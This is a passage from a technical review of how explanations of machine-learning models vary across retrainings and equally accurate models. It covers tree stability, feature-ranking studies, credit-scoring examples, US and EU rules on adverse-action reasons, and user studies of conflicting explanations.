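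When models trained on different samples give different explanations, the differences also reflect both sampling error and multiplicity. Every finite sample differs a little from the population. If one model clearly fits best, this error changes its explanation slightly, but if very different models fit almost equally well, it can change which one training selects. More data reduces the error but can't settle the choice between models that fit the population equally well.

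*Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) defines instability as how much a model's prediction for a person differs from that of another model trained on a similarly sized data set from the same population. Hospitals rarely have a second data set, so developers can use the bootstrap. They draw records from the original data with replacement, fit a model to each new set, and measure how much the predictions or explanations vary.

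### How much the samples overlap

Two random subsamples, each containing 70% of a data set, have about 70% of their records in common. In ten-fold cross-validation, where each model trains on nine tenths of the data, any two training sets share 89% of their records. Shared records make the models more alike. For a quantity that behaves like an average, the typical difference between two samples that share a fraction $s$ of their records is $\sqrt{1-s}$ times the difference between two samples of the same size with no records in common. This factor is 0.55 for the 70% subsamples and 0.33 for ten-fold cross-validation.

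In the linear model with true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a correlation of 0.95 between the features, and a noise variance of 1, two models fitted to separate samples of 700 cases would rank the features differently about 32% of the time. Two models fitted to 70% subsamples of the same 1,000 cases would do so only about 17% of the time, because the subsamples overlap. Bootstrap samples also overlap, but they repeat some cases and leave out others, which makes up for the variation lost to the overlap. Averages from two bootstrap samples differ about as much as averages from two independent samples of the full size.

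Stability scores from different resampling schemes are not directly comparable, because the training sets overlap by different amounts. *SIRUS* (2019) presents a method that extracts a short set of rules from a tree ensemble, using an importance threshold that controls the model's length, accuracy and stability. It estimates the stability of the rules by ten-fold cross-validation, in which any two training sets share 89% of their records. The rule sets should therefore agree more than they would if each came from new data.

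### Why a few records can reorder a tree

Ordinary tree software picks the question that best separates the outcomes, divides the records by their answers, and repeats this within each group. Suppose two questions each predict a complication well in 1,000 patients. Used by itself, question A classifies 800 patients correctly, and question B classifies 799. These include 100 patients whom only A classifies correctly and 99 whom only B does. If the software ranks questions by the number of correct classifications, it puts A at the root of the tree.

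If two of the patients whom only A classifies correctly are replaced with two whom only B classifies correctly, A's total falls to 798 and B's rises to 801, so B moves to the root. The first split is still right about 80% of the time, but A and B disagree about 199 patients, who now go down the opposite branch. The software uses the patients in each branch to choose the later questions there, so those questions and their cut-offs can change too. Replacing 0.2% of the records can therefore reorder the whole tree with little change in its accuracy.

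Even if A were truly better by a full percentage point and the two questions still disagreed about a fifth of patients, B would come out ahead in about 24% of samples of 1,000 patients. With samples of 10,000, this would fall to about 1%.

In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) counted how often each question came first in trees trained on bootstrap samples from six medical data sets.

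| Data set | Patients | Most common first question | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 35,954 | Coma score (100%) | None |
| Severe bleeding after trauma | 10,000 | Pulse rate (81%) | Coma score (10%) |
| Heart valve replacement | 2,148 | Conduction defect (63%) | Valve type (14%) |
| Thrombosis after vein treatment | 21,549 | Red-cell share of blood (60%) | Platelet count (14%) |
| Sarcoma | 930 | Tumor grade (47%) | A chemotherapy variable (25%) |
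| Breast cancer | 569 | Largest cell-nucleus perimeters (39%) | Average number of concave points (22%) |

Two randomly chosen breast cancer trees would start with the same feature at most 28% of the time. Stability depends only partly on the number of patients. The thrombosis data set is large, but only 1.59% of its patients, about 340 people, developed a thrombosis, so a few cases can still affect the tree. The trees also differed in their depth limits, which cannot affect the first question, and in their minimum leaf sizes, which occasionally could.

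### A distance between trees

To measure how much two trees differ, Bertsimas and Digalakis treat each tree as a collection of paths. A path sets a lower limit $l_j$ and an upper limit $u_j$ on each numerical feature $j$ and ends in a label. If all features are numerical, the distance between paths $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2R_j} + \lambda\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{labels differ}\}$$

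where $R_j$ is the full range of feature $j$. Suppose one path covers tumors larger than 5 cm and another covers tumors larger than 7 cm, in data where sizes run from 0 to 20 cm. This adds $2/40 = 0.05$ to the distance. The factor $\lambda$ sets the cost of a different label. One suggested value is twice the maximum depth, which would be 8 for trees of depth 4, so a different label can count far more than a shifted cut-off.

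A matching algorithm then pairs the paths of the two trees so that the total distance is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths, each leftover path adds a penalty based on how much of the feature ranges it covers. Bertsimas and Digalakis report the total as a percentage of an upper bound for trees of that depth. The percentages tend to be small. In one test, shifting a tree's cut-offs by an average of half their range produced an average distance of 12.5%.

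The distance doesn't count a change in the order of the questions as a change of reason if the final groups and labels are the same. However, it ignores how many patients follow each path. It also treats a switch from tumor perimeter to tumor area like a switch between unrelated features, even though the two measurements are nearly interchangeable.

### Choosing a tree that is likely to recur

Bertsimas and Digalakis use this distance to choose a stable tree. They train many trees on bootstrap samples of an initial part of the data, varying the depth and leaf size, and train a second collection in the same way on all the training data. For each tree in the second collection, they compute its average distance from the first collection and its AUC on held-out patients. They discard a tree if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. This left five trees on average,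 and a developer can choose among them according to how much stability matters.

An example with the sarcoma data compared this procedure with ordinary cross-validation by training on half the patients and then retraining on all of them. With ordinary cross-validation, the tree went from four levels and five features to two levels and two features, a distance of 11.21% between the two trees. With the new procedure, the tree kept the same features and one cut-off moved by about 7% of its range, a distance of 0.18%. This is a single example, and half the patients were in both trainings, but it repeated the whole procedure on the enlarged data.

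Across the six data sets, they compared the most accurate of the remaining trees with the most stable.

| Average over six data sets | Most accurate tree | Most stable tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.800 | 0.763 |
| Distance from earlier trees | 4.06% | 2.51% |
| Number of nodes | 55.9 | 43.5 |
| Different features among the top three across splits | 7.67 | 7.33 |

Stability improved by 38%, but AUC fell by 4.6%. That drop, almost 0.04, would put the stable tree outside many reasonable tolerances, so the models are not equally accurate. Compared with ordinary cross-validation, the drop was smaller or absent, and the most stable tree had a higher average AUC on three of the six data sets. This comparison may unfairly favor the procedure, though, because as described it could use the same held-out patients both to select the trees and to score them.

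The 38% improvement is also in the same distance that the procedure minimizes. The number of different features that ranked in the top three fell by only 4.4%, so trees with more similar paths did not agree much more about which features matter most. Part of the improvement could come from the stable trees being smaller.

Another approach is to update the existing tree. *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees* (2024) proposes a method called keep-regrow for data that arrive in batches. Over ten batches of 1,000 records, it performed similarly to full retraining, while each tree stayed closer to the previous one. This reduces what an auditor has to recheck. But a developer who started with a different batch could still end up with a different tree, because each tree depends on the ones before it.

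### Stable trees that are inaccurate

A tree with no questions would be identical in every retraining. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimal Survival Trees* that this is a practical problem for small samples. Survival trees predict how long a person will live or remain free of some event. In 1,000 simulations, they generated data from a known tree with three or four levels and trained the two trees in each pair on completely separate samples.

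The similarity score measures how much two trees agree on which people they group together. For each person, it takes the share of people in that person's leaf in one tree who are also in that person's leaf in the other, then averages this over everyone and in both directions. Trees trained on 100 or 200 records were more similar to each other than trees trained on 500, but less accurate. Many of these smaller-sample trees had hardly any splits. With one program, ctree, 33.1% of the trees trained on 100 records had fewer than two.

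Small trees also score higher by chance. Two unrelated trees with two equal leaves each would score 0.5, while two with eight equal leaves each would score 0.125. This makes the similarity of the smallest trees even less impressive. Above 1,000 records, similarity and accuracy both increased with sample size for all three programs in the study.

### Feature rankings across many data sets

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested explanations on a much wider range of tabular data. They used 13 classification and 13 regression data sets, ranging from 71 records with 4,088 gene measurements to 52,397 blog posts. For each data set, they drew 100 random training sets containing 70% of the records, trained each type of model on them and ranked the features by importance. The models with built-in importance scores included linear models, decision trees,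 random forests and boosted trees. For neural networks, they used post-hoc methods such as gradients. They also applied Shapley values and permutation importance, which scrambles one feature at a time, to several types of model.

They compared the top ten features in each pair of rankings by average overlap:

$$\mathrm{AO} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{d=1}^{k}\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

where $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ features in each ranking and $k$ is 10. Features near the top count more because they enter more terms of the sum. If two rankings agree except that the top two features trade places, only the term for $d=1$ is lost and the score is 0.9.

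Rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. No method was the most stable on every data set, but random forests were the most stable on average, whether the ranking came from their own importance scores or from permutation. Linear models and trees were usually more stable than neural networks. For logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, the average overlap was 0.806 on one genetic data set and 0.224 on another, although both had more features than records. This model has only one best solution for a given sample and penalty, so the instability should come mainly from the new samples and from the penalty, which the researchers retuned on each sample.

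Comparisons between data sets are less reliable because the score isn't corrected for chance. Random rankings of $p$ features have an expected average overlap of $(k+1)/(2p)$, which is 0.42 for the wine data, with 13 features, and almost zero for a data set with thousands of genes. Most methods scored around 0.9 on the wine data, well above chance. But several regression data sets have few features, which could partly explain why rankings were more stable in regression than in classification.

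The scoring method can also matter as much as the model. On a DNA-sequencing data set, permutation importance for random forests had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method, including the forests' own scores, was below 0.3. Ties are one possible cause. If scrambling most features changes nothing, those features all score zero, and software that lists tied features in a fixed order will return much the same list every time.

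Gan and colleagues used scikit-learn's default settings, under which a decision tree normally keeps growing until its leaves contain only one class, so the trees in this study were larger than those people can easily read. They also ranked features instead of comparing paths. Their results therefore give little indication of how stable a seven-leaf tree would be.

Higher accuracy did not reliably go with more stable rankings. The researchers compared methods within each data set and, after correcting for multiple tests, found that more accurate methods were significantly more stable in two classification and two regression data sets. In one of these four, the result came from a few neural-network methods with almost no accuracy or stability. The researchers also compared each method's accuracy and stability across data sets, and found no significant relationship for any method.

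Gan and colleagues conclude that accuracy and stability are not associated, but their tests could easily have missed an association. With 13 data sets and a correction for testing 13 methods, a correlation had to exceed about 0.74 to be significant, and several methods showed a positive trend. The evidence is strong enough to reject accuracy as a substitute for measuring stability, but not to rule out a moderate relationship between them.

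A feature ranking leaves out much of what an additive model or prototype network shows. For example, a feature can have the same overall importance in two additive models but differently shaped curves. Researchers can compare the centered curves at each feature value, giving less weight to values that few people have. For prototype networks, they would first have to match the prototypes across models.

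### What varied in EvoXplain

*EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2025) reports that even logistic regression can produce several distinct explanations when trained repeatedly on the same data. This seems to contradict the fact that logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has only one best solution.

The explanations differed because the penalty changed between runs. Bensmail used a solver with no random step and varied the setting $C$ from 0.01 to 100, where a smaller value means a stronger penalty. The runs used the breast cancer set and COMPAS, each with ten train–test splits and 1,000 runs per split. When $C$ stayed at 1, all 1,000 explanations in each split were practically identical, so the experiment measures sensitivity to a training setting rather than to the seed.

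Bensmail used SHAP, but for logistic regression the scores are close to a built-in explanation, because a feature's average absolute SHAP value is the size of its weight times the feature's average distance from its mean. As $C$ changed, the explanations moved along a smooth arc. A clustering program divided this arc into two groups in every split, and Bensmail interprets the groups as two distinct ways of reasoning.

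The clustering is weak evidence for that interpretation. The program allowed a single cluster only when the explanations were nearly identical. Otherwise it chose between two and eight, so it would have divided any continuous arc. Bensmail cites high silhouette scores, which compare each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. For breast cancer, the scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.82, where 1 means perfect separation. But points spread evenly along a straight line, which have no clusters, would still score about 0.63 if the line were cut in half. The explanations seem to bunch toward the ends of the arc, but there may be no gap between two kinds of explanation.

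Bensmail also states that runs with identical values of $C$ can end up in different clusters. This should not happen with fixed data and a deterministic solver. In the supporting table, $C$ has nearly the same average in both clusters, mostly between 10 and 12, with a standard deviation of about 20. Randomly assigning values of $C$ spread evenly on a logarithmic scale would give an average of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 20.6. But the plots for breast cancer show strong penalties at one end of the arc and weak ones at the other. The table may pair the wrong values of $C$ with the runs.

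The models in the two clusters had similar accuracy, about 96% on the breast cancer data, but they did not always make the same predictions. In one split, a model from one cluster gave a malignant tumor a 72% probability of being malignant, and a model from the other gave it 4%. Some of the difference in explanations therefore comes with a difference in predictions.

For random forests, Bensmail varied the random samples of records and features together with the number of trees, their depth, the minimum leaf size and the number of features available at each split. The explanations again formed separate groups at similar accuracy. Without a comparison that holds these settings fixed, we can't tell how much of the variation a new seed alone would cause. The number of available features alone could have a large effect, because limiting each split to a few features spreads importance more widely.

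The results still matter for retraining, because many training procedures tune the penalty on each new sample. A small change in the data could then lead to a different value of $C$ and move the explanation along the arc, even though the solution for each value is unique. On the breast cancer data, the main direction of variation across all ten splits followed the penalty and accounted for 69% of the variance. The next direction, which separated the splits, accounted for 7%. Fixing the penalty in advance might therefore make these explanations much more stable.

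### Whether more data bring explanations together

When a model has a single best solution, more data should make the explanations from different samples agree, as in the linear example. More data should also lead retrained trees to choose the same root question when two are nearly tied, unless the two are exactly equally good.

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, used five tabular data sets to test whether explanations stay the same when models are retrained on different samples. For each data set, they trained the three best of 17 model types on increasingly large subsets, starting with 16 records. At each size, they compared the SHAP values of the models produced by ten-fold cross-validation. Explanations varied widely below 128 records and generally became more alike as the subsets grew.

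The statistical support for a link between sample size and agreement is uneven. Among models of the same type, the correlation between the two was 0.89 on COMPAS, 0.46 on diabetes data and 0.41 on heart-disease data, but only the COMPAS result was significant after correction for multiple tests. On German credit data, where the models predicted poorly, the correlation was 0.08. On a small data set about students, agreement was already high at the smallest sample sizes.

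When Poiret and colleagues compared each model's explanation with a consensus instead, the correlation with sample size rose to 0.86 on the diabetes data and 0.88 on the heart-disease data but fell to 0.77 on COMPAS. All three results were significant after correction. However, the consensus was the average explanation of these models at the largest sample size, so the models trained on the most data would tend to be closest to it anyway.

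Agreement sometimes started high with very small samples, fell as the sample grew and then rose again. The survival trees followed a similar pattern, with pairs trained on 100 or 200 records agreeing more than pairs trained on 500. A developer who sees retrainings agree on a small sample should therefore check whether the models predict well before treating it as a good sign. Accuracy also changes with sample size, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of more data on agreement between equally accurate models.

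More data may not bring the explanations of different types of model into agreement. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made identical predictions and found that they gave importance to different features in more than a third of cases. Linear models and trees differed systematically, across several seeds and with both SHAP and LIME. The paper argues that this disagreement comes from how each type of model represents feature contributions, so more data or better tuning would not remove it. A developer who retrains a linear model on ten times as much data can expect its weights to stabilize, but a tree trained on the same data might still give importance to different features.

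## What disagreement means for trusting a model's own explanation

If equally accurate models explain the same decision differently, whether to trust one model's explanation depends partly on how someone wants to use it. Suppose a lender has two equally accurate additive scoring models. Each gives an applicant points for three factors and approves anyone who reaches 60. Both give one applicant 50 points, so both refuse. To find the main reason, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored 60 or just above.

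| Factor | Model A: applicant | Model A: average | Model A: shortfall | Model B: applicant | Model B: average | Model B: shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving debt | 10 | 24 | 14 | 20 | 21 | 1 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 18 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 23 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 22 | 18 | −4 | 22 | 18 | −4 |
| Total | 50 | 62 | 12 | 50 | 62 | 12 |

The main reason is debt in model A and inquiries in model B. The numbers are hypothetical, but among the similarly accurate loan models that Rudin and colleagues compared, one relied most on debt and another on inquiries.

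### Four uses of an explanation

A developer debugging model A needs to know what model A computes. If a data error has inflated some applicants' debts, the explanation correctly identifies debt as a factor that can take many points off their scores, even if the same error would hardly affect model B. Instability becomes a problem when the developer retrains the model, because the new one may have different faults. *Revisiting Rashomon* (D'Amour, 2021) describes a study in which 40 researchers trained several versions of image, language and medical models, usually changing only the initial weights. The versions did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their results varied much more, sometimes by an order of magnitude, on stress tests such as classifying pixelated images. A developer therefore has to repeat the debugging after each retraining.

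An applicant may want to contest the decision because the lender's records are wrong. Suppose correcting a record would raise the applicant's points for that factor to the average in the table. In model A, correcting the debt record brings the total to 64, enough for approval, while correcting the inquiries brings it only to 52. In model B, the totals are 51 and 65. The applicant needs the explanation from the model that made the decision, and that explanation is no less useful because the other model exists.

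The applicant could also contest the lender's choice of model, which makes the other equally accurate models relevant. If one of them would approve the loan, the applicant can ask why the lender used one that refuses it. The case is weaker if they would all refuse the loan for different reasons, because the refusal then doesn't depend on which model the lender chose, although the advice on how to get approved still depends on that choice.

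Instability is more damaging when a researcher wants to learn about the world. Model A's explanation points to debt as the better sign of this applicant's risk, model B's points to inquiries, and the models' accuracy gives no reason to believe one over the other. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proposes comparing the explanations of equally good models and having more confidence in any one of them if they agree, though it presents this as a hypothesis. Agreement is also limited evidence, because every good model might rely on the same stand-in for a cause that nobody recorded.

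Finally, someone may want to use an explanation to predict how the next version of the model will score applicants. An explanation could be faithful to the current model and still be bad advice for this purpose. If the lender refuses the applicant because model A counts debt heavily, the applicant might spend a year paying it down. But if the lender has switched to model B by then, the applicant's score rises to only 51.

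### How often credit models give different reasons

In *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured such disagreements on two credit data sets and one data set of car-insurance claims. For each data set, they trained logistic regressions and two kinds of neural network with 408 combinations of settings and three random seeds per combination. They put the best 36 of these 1,224 models in one group. For a second group, they trained 100 models with the best settings, changing only the seed.

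They then used Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, to explain the predictions for 1,000 people, and compared the three most important features for each pair of models in a group. They used the same random samples for every model, so two models with identical outputs would get identical explanations. The table shows how often the top three features, or the directions of their effects, differed between two models. It also shows how often a top-three feature raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

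| Data set | New seed: different top three | New seed: opposite directions | Best 36 models: different top three | Best 36 models: opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards | 51.1% | 2.3% | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Serious late payment | 35.6% | 2.4% | 59.9% | 11.1% |
| Insurance claims | 43.4% | 0.2% | 76.6% | 13.0% |

Retraining with a new seed often changed the list of three leading features but rarely reversed the direction of one. Two lists counted as different even if they shared two of their three features. Reversals were more common in longer lists and with another version of Shapley values. With both the longer lists and the other version, reversals reached 20.1% between seeds on the credit-card data.

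The comparison includes every pair of models, so some of these disagreements are between models that also made different predictions. If the lender approved half the applicants, two models would disagree on 4.35–12.7% of decisions, depending on the data set and group. But uncertainty about a person's prediction was a poor guide to whether the models agreed on the reasons. The two were practically uncorrelated on two data sets and weakly to moderately correlated on the third.

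These explanations are post-hoc, so the rates may not apply to models with built-in ones. The two kinds are similar in linear regression, where Brunet and colleagues show that a feature's Shapley value is the feature's weight times its value. They also prove that, for a given tolerance, the Shapley value's sign can reverse more easily when the feature varies little or has a strong positive correlation with another.

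### Does disagreement make a single explanation arbitrary?

Brunet and colleagues ask how an applicant would react to learning that their number of existing credit lines counted heavily against them, but would have counted in their favor under a trivially different model. In their view, the data do not necessarily fully determine a "data driven" explanation. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a paper on predicting actions in autonomous driving, goes further. It calls the idea of a single true rationale for each prediction an "illusion" and recommends asking which rationales are possible for a good model.

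The argument is persuasive if a reason is supposed to justify how the lender treated someone. If the random seed determined whether the lender used model A or model B, it also determined whether the lender cited debt or inquiries to the applicant. The lender has no better grounds for giving one reason than the other.

But the applicant wants to know why this lender refused, and the range of explanations possible across good models doesn't answer that. Model A gave the applicant 14 fewer points for debt than the average, and the existence of other models doesn't change that. The impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues implies that no single ranking of debt and inquiries could be faithful to both models. Brunet and colleagues concede that explanations may vary between models precisely because the explanations are faithful.

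Brunet and colleagues reply that the variation is still worrying if the explanation serves as a justification or if a loan applicant will act on it. Someone who is told they were refused a loan because of debt will probably assume that less debt would help next time. They therefore want lenders to be explicit about an explanation's scope, and add that an explanation may have little value without some guarantee of how long the model will stay in use.

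Separating the explanation from the choice of model seems the right way to settle most of the dispute. The explanation is true of model A, but the choice of model A was arbitrary. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) similarly distinguishes the fixed score each person has once a lender has picked a model from the distribution of scores that training could have produced. An explanation can be accurate about the fixed score without justifying the choice of model.

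This defense works only if the explanation is faithful. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a loan applicant who receives several explanations of one decision by one fixed model, with no overlap in their top three features. Those explanations can't be defended as descriptions of different models. Built-in explanations usually avoid that problem, but they can omit the step that matters, as the coded selections in graph networks do. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure in text, where a model could first classify a review, then select one word if the review is positive and two if it is negative.

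### Choosing a better model

Rudin and colleagues see having many good models mainly as an opportunity. A developer who has the whole Rashomon set can use a simple program to check each model against further requirements. For example, the lender might require that predicted risk never fall as missed payments increase, or that the model meet a particular standard of fairness. Rudin and colleagues report that users are rarely satisfied with the first interpretable model an algorithm produces, because they can see flaws in it. With the whole set, users can look for a model that already meets their needs instead of formulating and solving a new optimization problem for every correction.

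On this view, the disagreement between models A and B is useful to the lender. A loan officer might know that many applicants have several recent inquiries because they compared offers for a single loan. That would be a reason to prefer model A, or to look for a model that counts such inquiries as one.

The same freedom allows cherry-picking. Suppose one in ten equally accurate models never cites a factor that the lender finds embarrassing. If the lender trains 20 models independently, the chance of finding at least one such model is

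$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

The lender's model would give faithful explanations, but examining that model alone would not reveal how the lender chose it. An honest doctor can cause a related problem by picking the decision tree that best fits current medical opinion, because the tree's explanations are then not independent evidence for that opinion.

Accepting the first model that training produces leaves the choice of model to the random seed. The Rashomon set can also help outsiders check a lender's claims because, as Rudin and colleagues point out, it lets them verify whether a fairer model with similar accuracy exists. This works best where algorithms can find the whole set. Proto-RSet and the Rashomon slice cover only some of the good prototype and concept models, so failing to find a better model among those doesn't prove that none exists.

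A lender can limit cherry-picking by declaring its criteria for choosing a model before looking at any explanations and by keeping a record of every model it considered. It should also test the chosen model on new data, because the best-looking of many candidates may have scored well on accuracy or fairness partly by luck.

### Averages, ranges and constraints

The lender could average the explanations from models A and B instead of choosing between the models. The average shortfall is 7.5 points for debt and 8.5 for inquiries, so inquiries become the main reason. This is misleading if the lender uses model A, because correcting the inquiries would add only 2 points.

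Because the models are additive, the lender could deploy their average, and the averaged explanation would be faithful to it. But under the averaged model, correcting the debt record would bring the applicant's total to 57.5, and correcting the inquiries would bring it to 58.5. Neither correction alone would be enough for approval, although each of the original models would have approved the applicant after one of them.

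D'Amour doubts that averaging solves the underlying problem. He writes that when several causal models contradict each other but fit the data equally well, averaging them rarely gives the right answer. In the study he describes, averaged models often did better on stress tests, but where results varied widely between models, the average could do worse than the best single model.

*Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes ensembles as a way to make explanations more consistent. Large ensembles can indeed remove most of the effect of the seed, but the result still depends on how the developer trains the members. Suppose a recipe produces model A 60% of the time and model B 40% of the time. The average shortfalls in a large ensemble are

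$$0.6 \times 14 + 0.4 \times 1 = 8.8 \text{ for debt}, \qquad 0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 15 = 7.2 \text{ for inquiries}$$

Any other large ensemble from this recipe will also put debt first. But if a slightly different, equally accurate recipe reverses the proportions, the shortfalls become 6.2 for debt and 9.8 for inquiries, and its ensembles will consistently put inquiries first. The choice between reasons then depends on the recipe instead of the seed. That is an improvement if the developer can justify the recipe, but many settings are as hard to justify as a seed.

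Ensembles can also hide the disagreement from the people it affects. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, point out that ensembles conceal the existence of other good models, which makes the system harder to challenge, and often add little accuracy when the task is to predict people's behavior.

Another response is to report a range. Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, construct a set of explanations that, with high probability, includes the explanation of the process that generated the data. This suits a researcher who wants to learn about that process, since explaining a single model may reveal little about it. It is less helpful to the applicant, who would learn that debt took off between 1 and 14 points and inquiries between 2 and 15. Like the ranges in model class reliance, these ranges also hide that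 the two factors together took off 16 points in each model. Reporting a tie between the factors would also misdescribe model A.

D'Amour favors adding information that rules out some of the models. Developers can specify their requirements more precisely, use stress tests, build in well-founded domain knowledge and collect better data. In the credit example, the lender could record which inquiries came from comparing offers for the same loan and test whether the remaining inquiries still predict default. If they don't, the lender has evidence against model B. Capping the points an applicant can lose for inquiries would also exclude model B and make retrained models agree more, but without evidence for the cap, their agreement would only reflect the lender's rule.

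### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which covers discrimination in lending. It requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant either the specific principal reasons or notice of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that saying the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

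The official commentary, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) as *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, but need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant. The commentary adds that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

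These rules concern the system the lender used and do not require checking whether a retrained model would produce the same reason. If the lender used model A, a notice that ranked reasons by their average over models A and B would be hard to reconcile with the duty to disclose the actual reasons, although this is an inference from the text.

The commentary also gives lenders some freedom in how they select reasons from a single model. The credit example uses one acceptable method, which compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the pass mark. Another compares the applicant with the average for all applicants. Suppose those averages in model A were 25 points for debt and 36 for inquiries. The applicant's shortfalls would then be 15 and 18, so inquiries would come first. A lender could avoid most of the difference by listing both factors, but even in a faithful additive model,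 the main reason depends on the comparison chosen.

Meyer and colleagues cite the argument that, under credit law, a lender may find it harder to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. That argument concerns the choice of model, but the notice rule requires only the reasons for the decision the lender made.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on these notices, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Circulars are guidance, so this did not repeal the regulation. A later amendment to the regulation took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, it removed the test for disparate impact, which applies to practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special-purpose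 credit programs. The CFPB's own summary lists the same three subjects and mentions no change to the notices.

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act bear on explanations, but neither requires an explanation to stay the same after retraining. Article 13 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the organizations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly and adversely affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk.

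Article 13 does not yet apply to credit scoring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, the amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Those sections will apply to credit scoring and other stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems that are high-risk under product-safety law from August 2, 2028.

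Article 86's starting date is less clear. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide Agent Liability EU published before the amendment, gives the original date as August 2, 2026. The article belongs to a different chapter, which the postponement does not cover as SRD Rechtsanwälte describe it. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed Section 1. Applicants may therefore find it difficult to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

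### How people respond to conflicting explanations

Several user studies resemble the case of models A and B, but each differs from it in an important way. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews with predictions from a model that was wrong about eight of them. Some participants also saw the words that supported each prediction, highlighted by the post-hoc method LIME. Others saw this explanation along with a second model's opposite prediction and the explanation for it.

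Participants who saw both models' explanations agreed with the first model's mistakes significantly less often than those who saw only the first model's explanations. They also trusted the predictions least of any group. Another group saw evidence for and against each prediction from the first model alone, and agreed with its mistakes more often than those who saw both models' explanations. The second model's disagreement therefore seems to have helped participants reject mistakes, beyond any effect of the extra information.

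Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. If people rejected more of the wrong predictions without becoming more accurate, they may also have rejected more of the correct ones. The models were not equally accurate (87% and 79%) and always gave opposite answers, so the experiment does not show how people would respond if two models agreed on the answer and differed only in their reasons.

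*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found a similar benefit from showing people arguments for and against a language model's answer. Participants who saw both were wrong least often when they judged an answer correct. Each group had only 25 people, and the arguments did not come from retrained models.

Meyer and colleagues surveyed people about equally good models that make different decisions. After learning about the problem, each participant considered one of eight tasks. Participants thought the disagreement might make individual outcomes unfair, but they did not conclude that using a model was inappropriate. They strongly opposed simply using one model or deciding at random, and tended to prefer that a human expert decide when the models disagree. These findings are relevant to applicants whom one model would approve and another refuse. People may feel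 differently when every model refuses an applicant and only the reasons vary.

Zheng and colleagues studied unstable explanations by editing the input instead of retraining the model. Their two models selected words from film reviews and predicted the sentiment from those words. The researchers replaced one word at a time with a close synonym, such as "narrative" for "story." Even when the prediction stayed the same, the edit changed the selected words in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other.

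They then tested whether graduate students with machine-learning experience could anticipate these changes. After seeing ten examples, each student answered 20 questions about which of two sets of selections came from the model. The students answered 45 of 80 questions correctly, while guessing would average 40. Guessing would produce at least 45 correct answers about 16% of the time, so the result is consistent with the students having no ability to anticipate the changes, but the study is too small to rule out a slight ability. If students can't anticipate how one model responds to a synonym, they seem unlikely to foresee what a retrained model would select, though the study did not test this.
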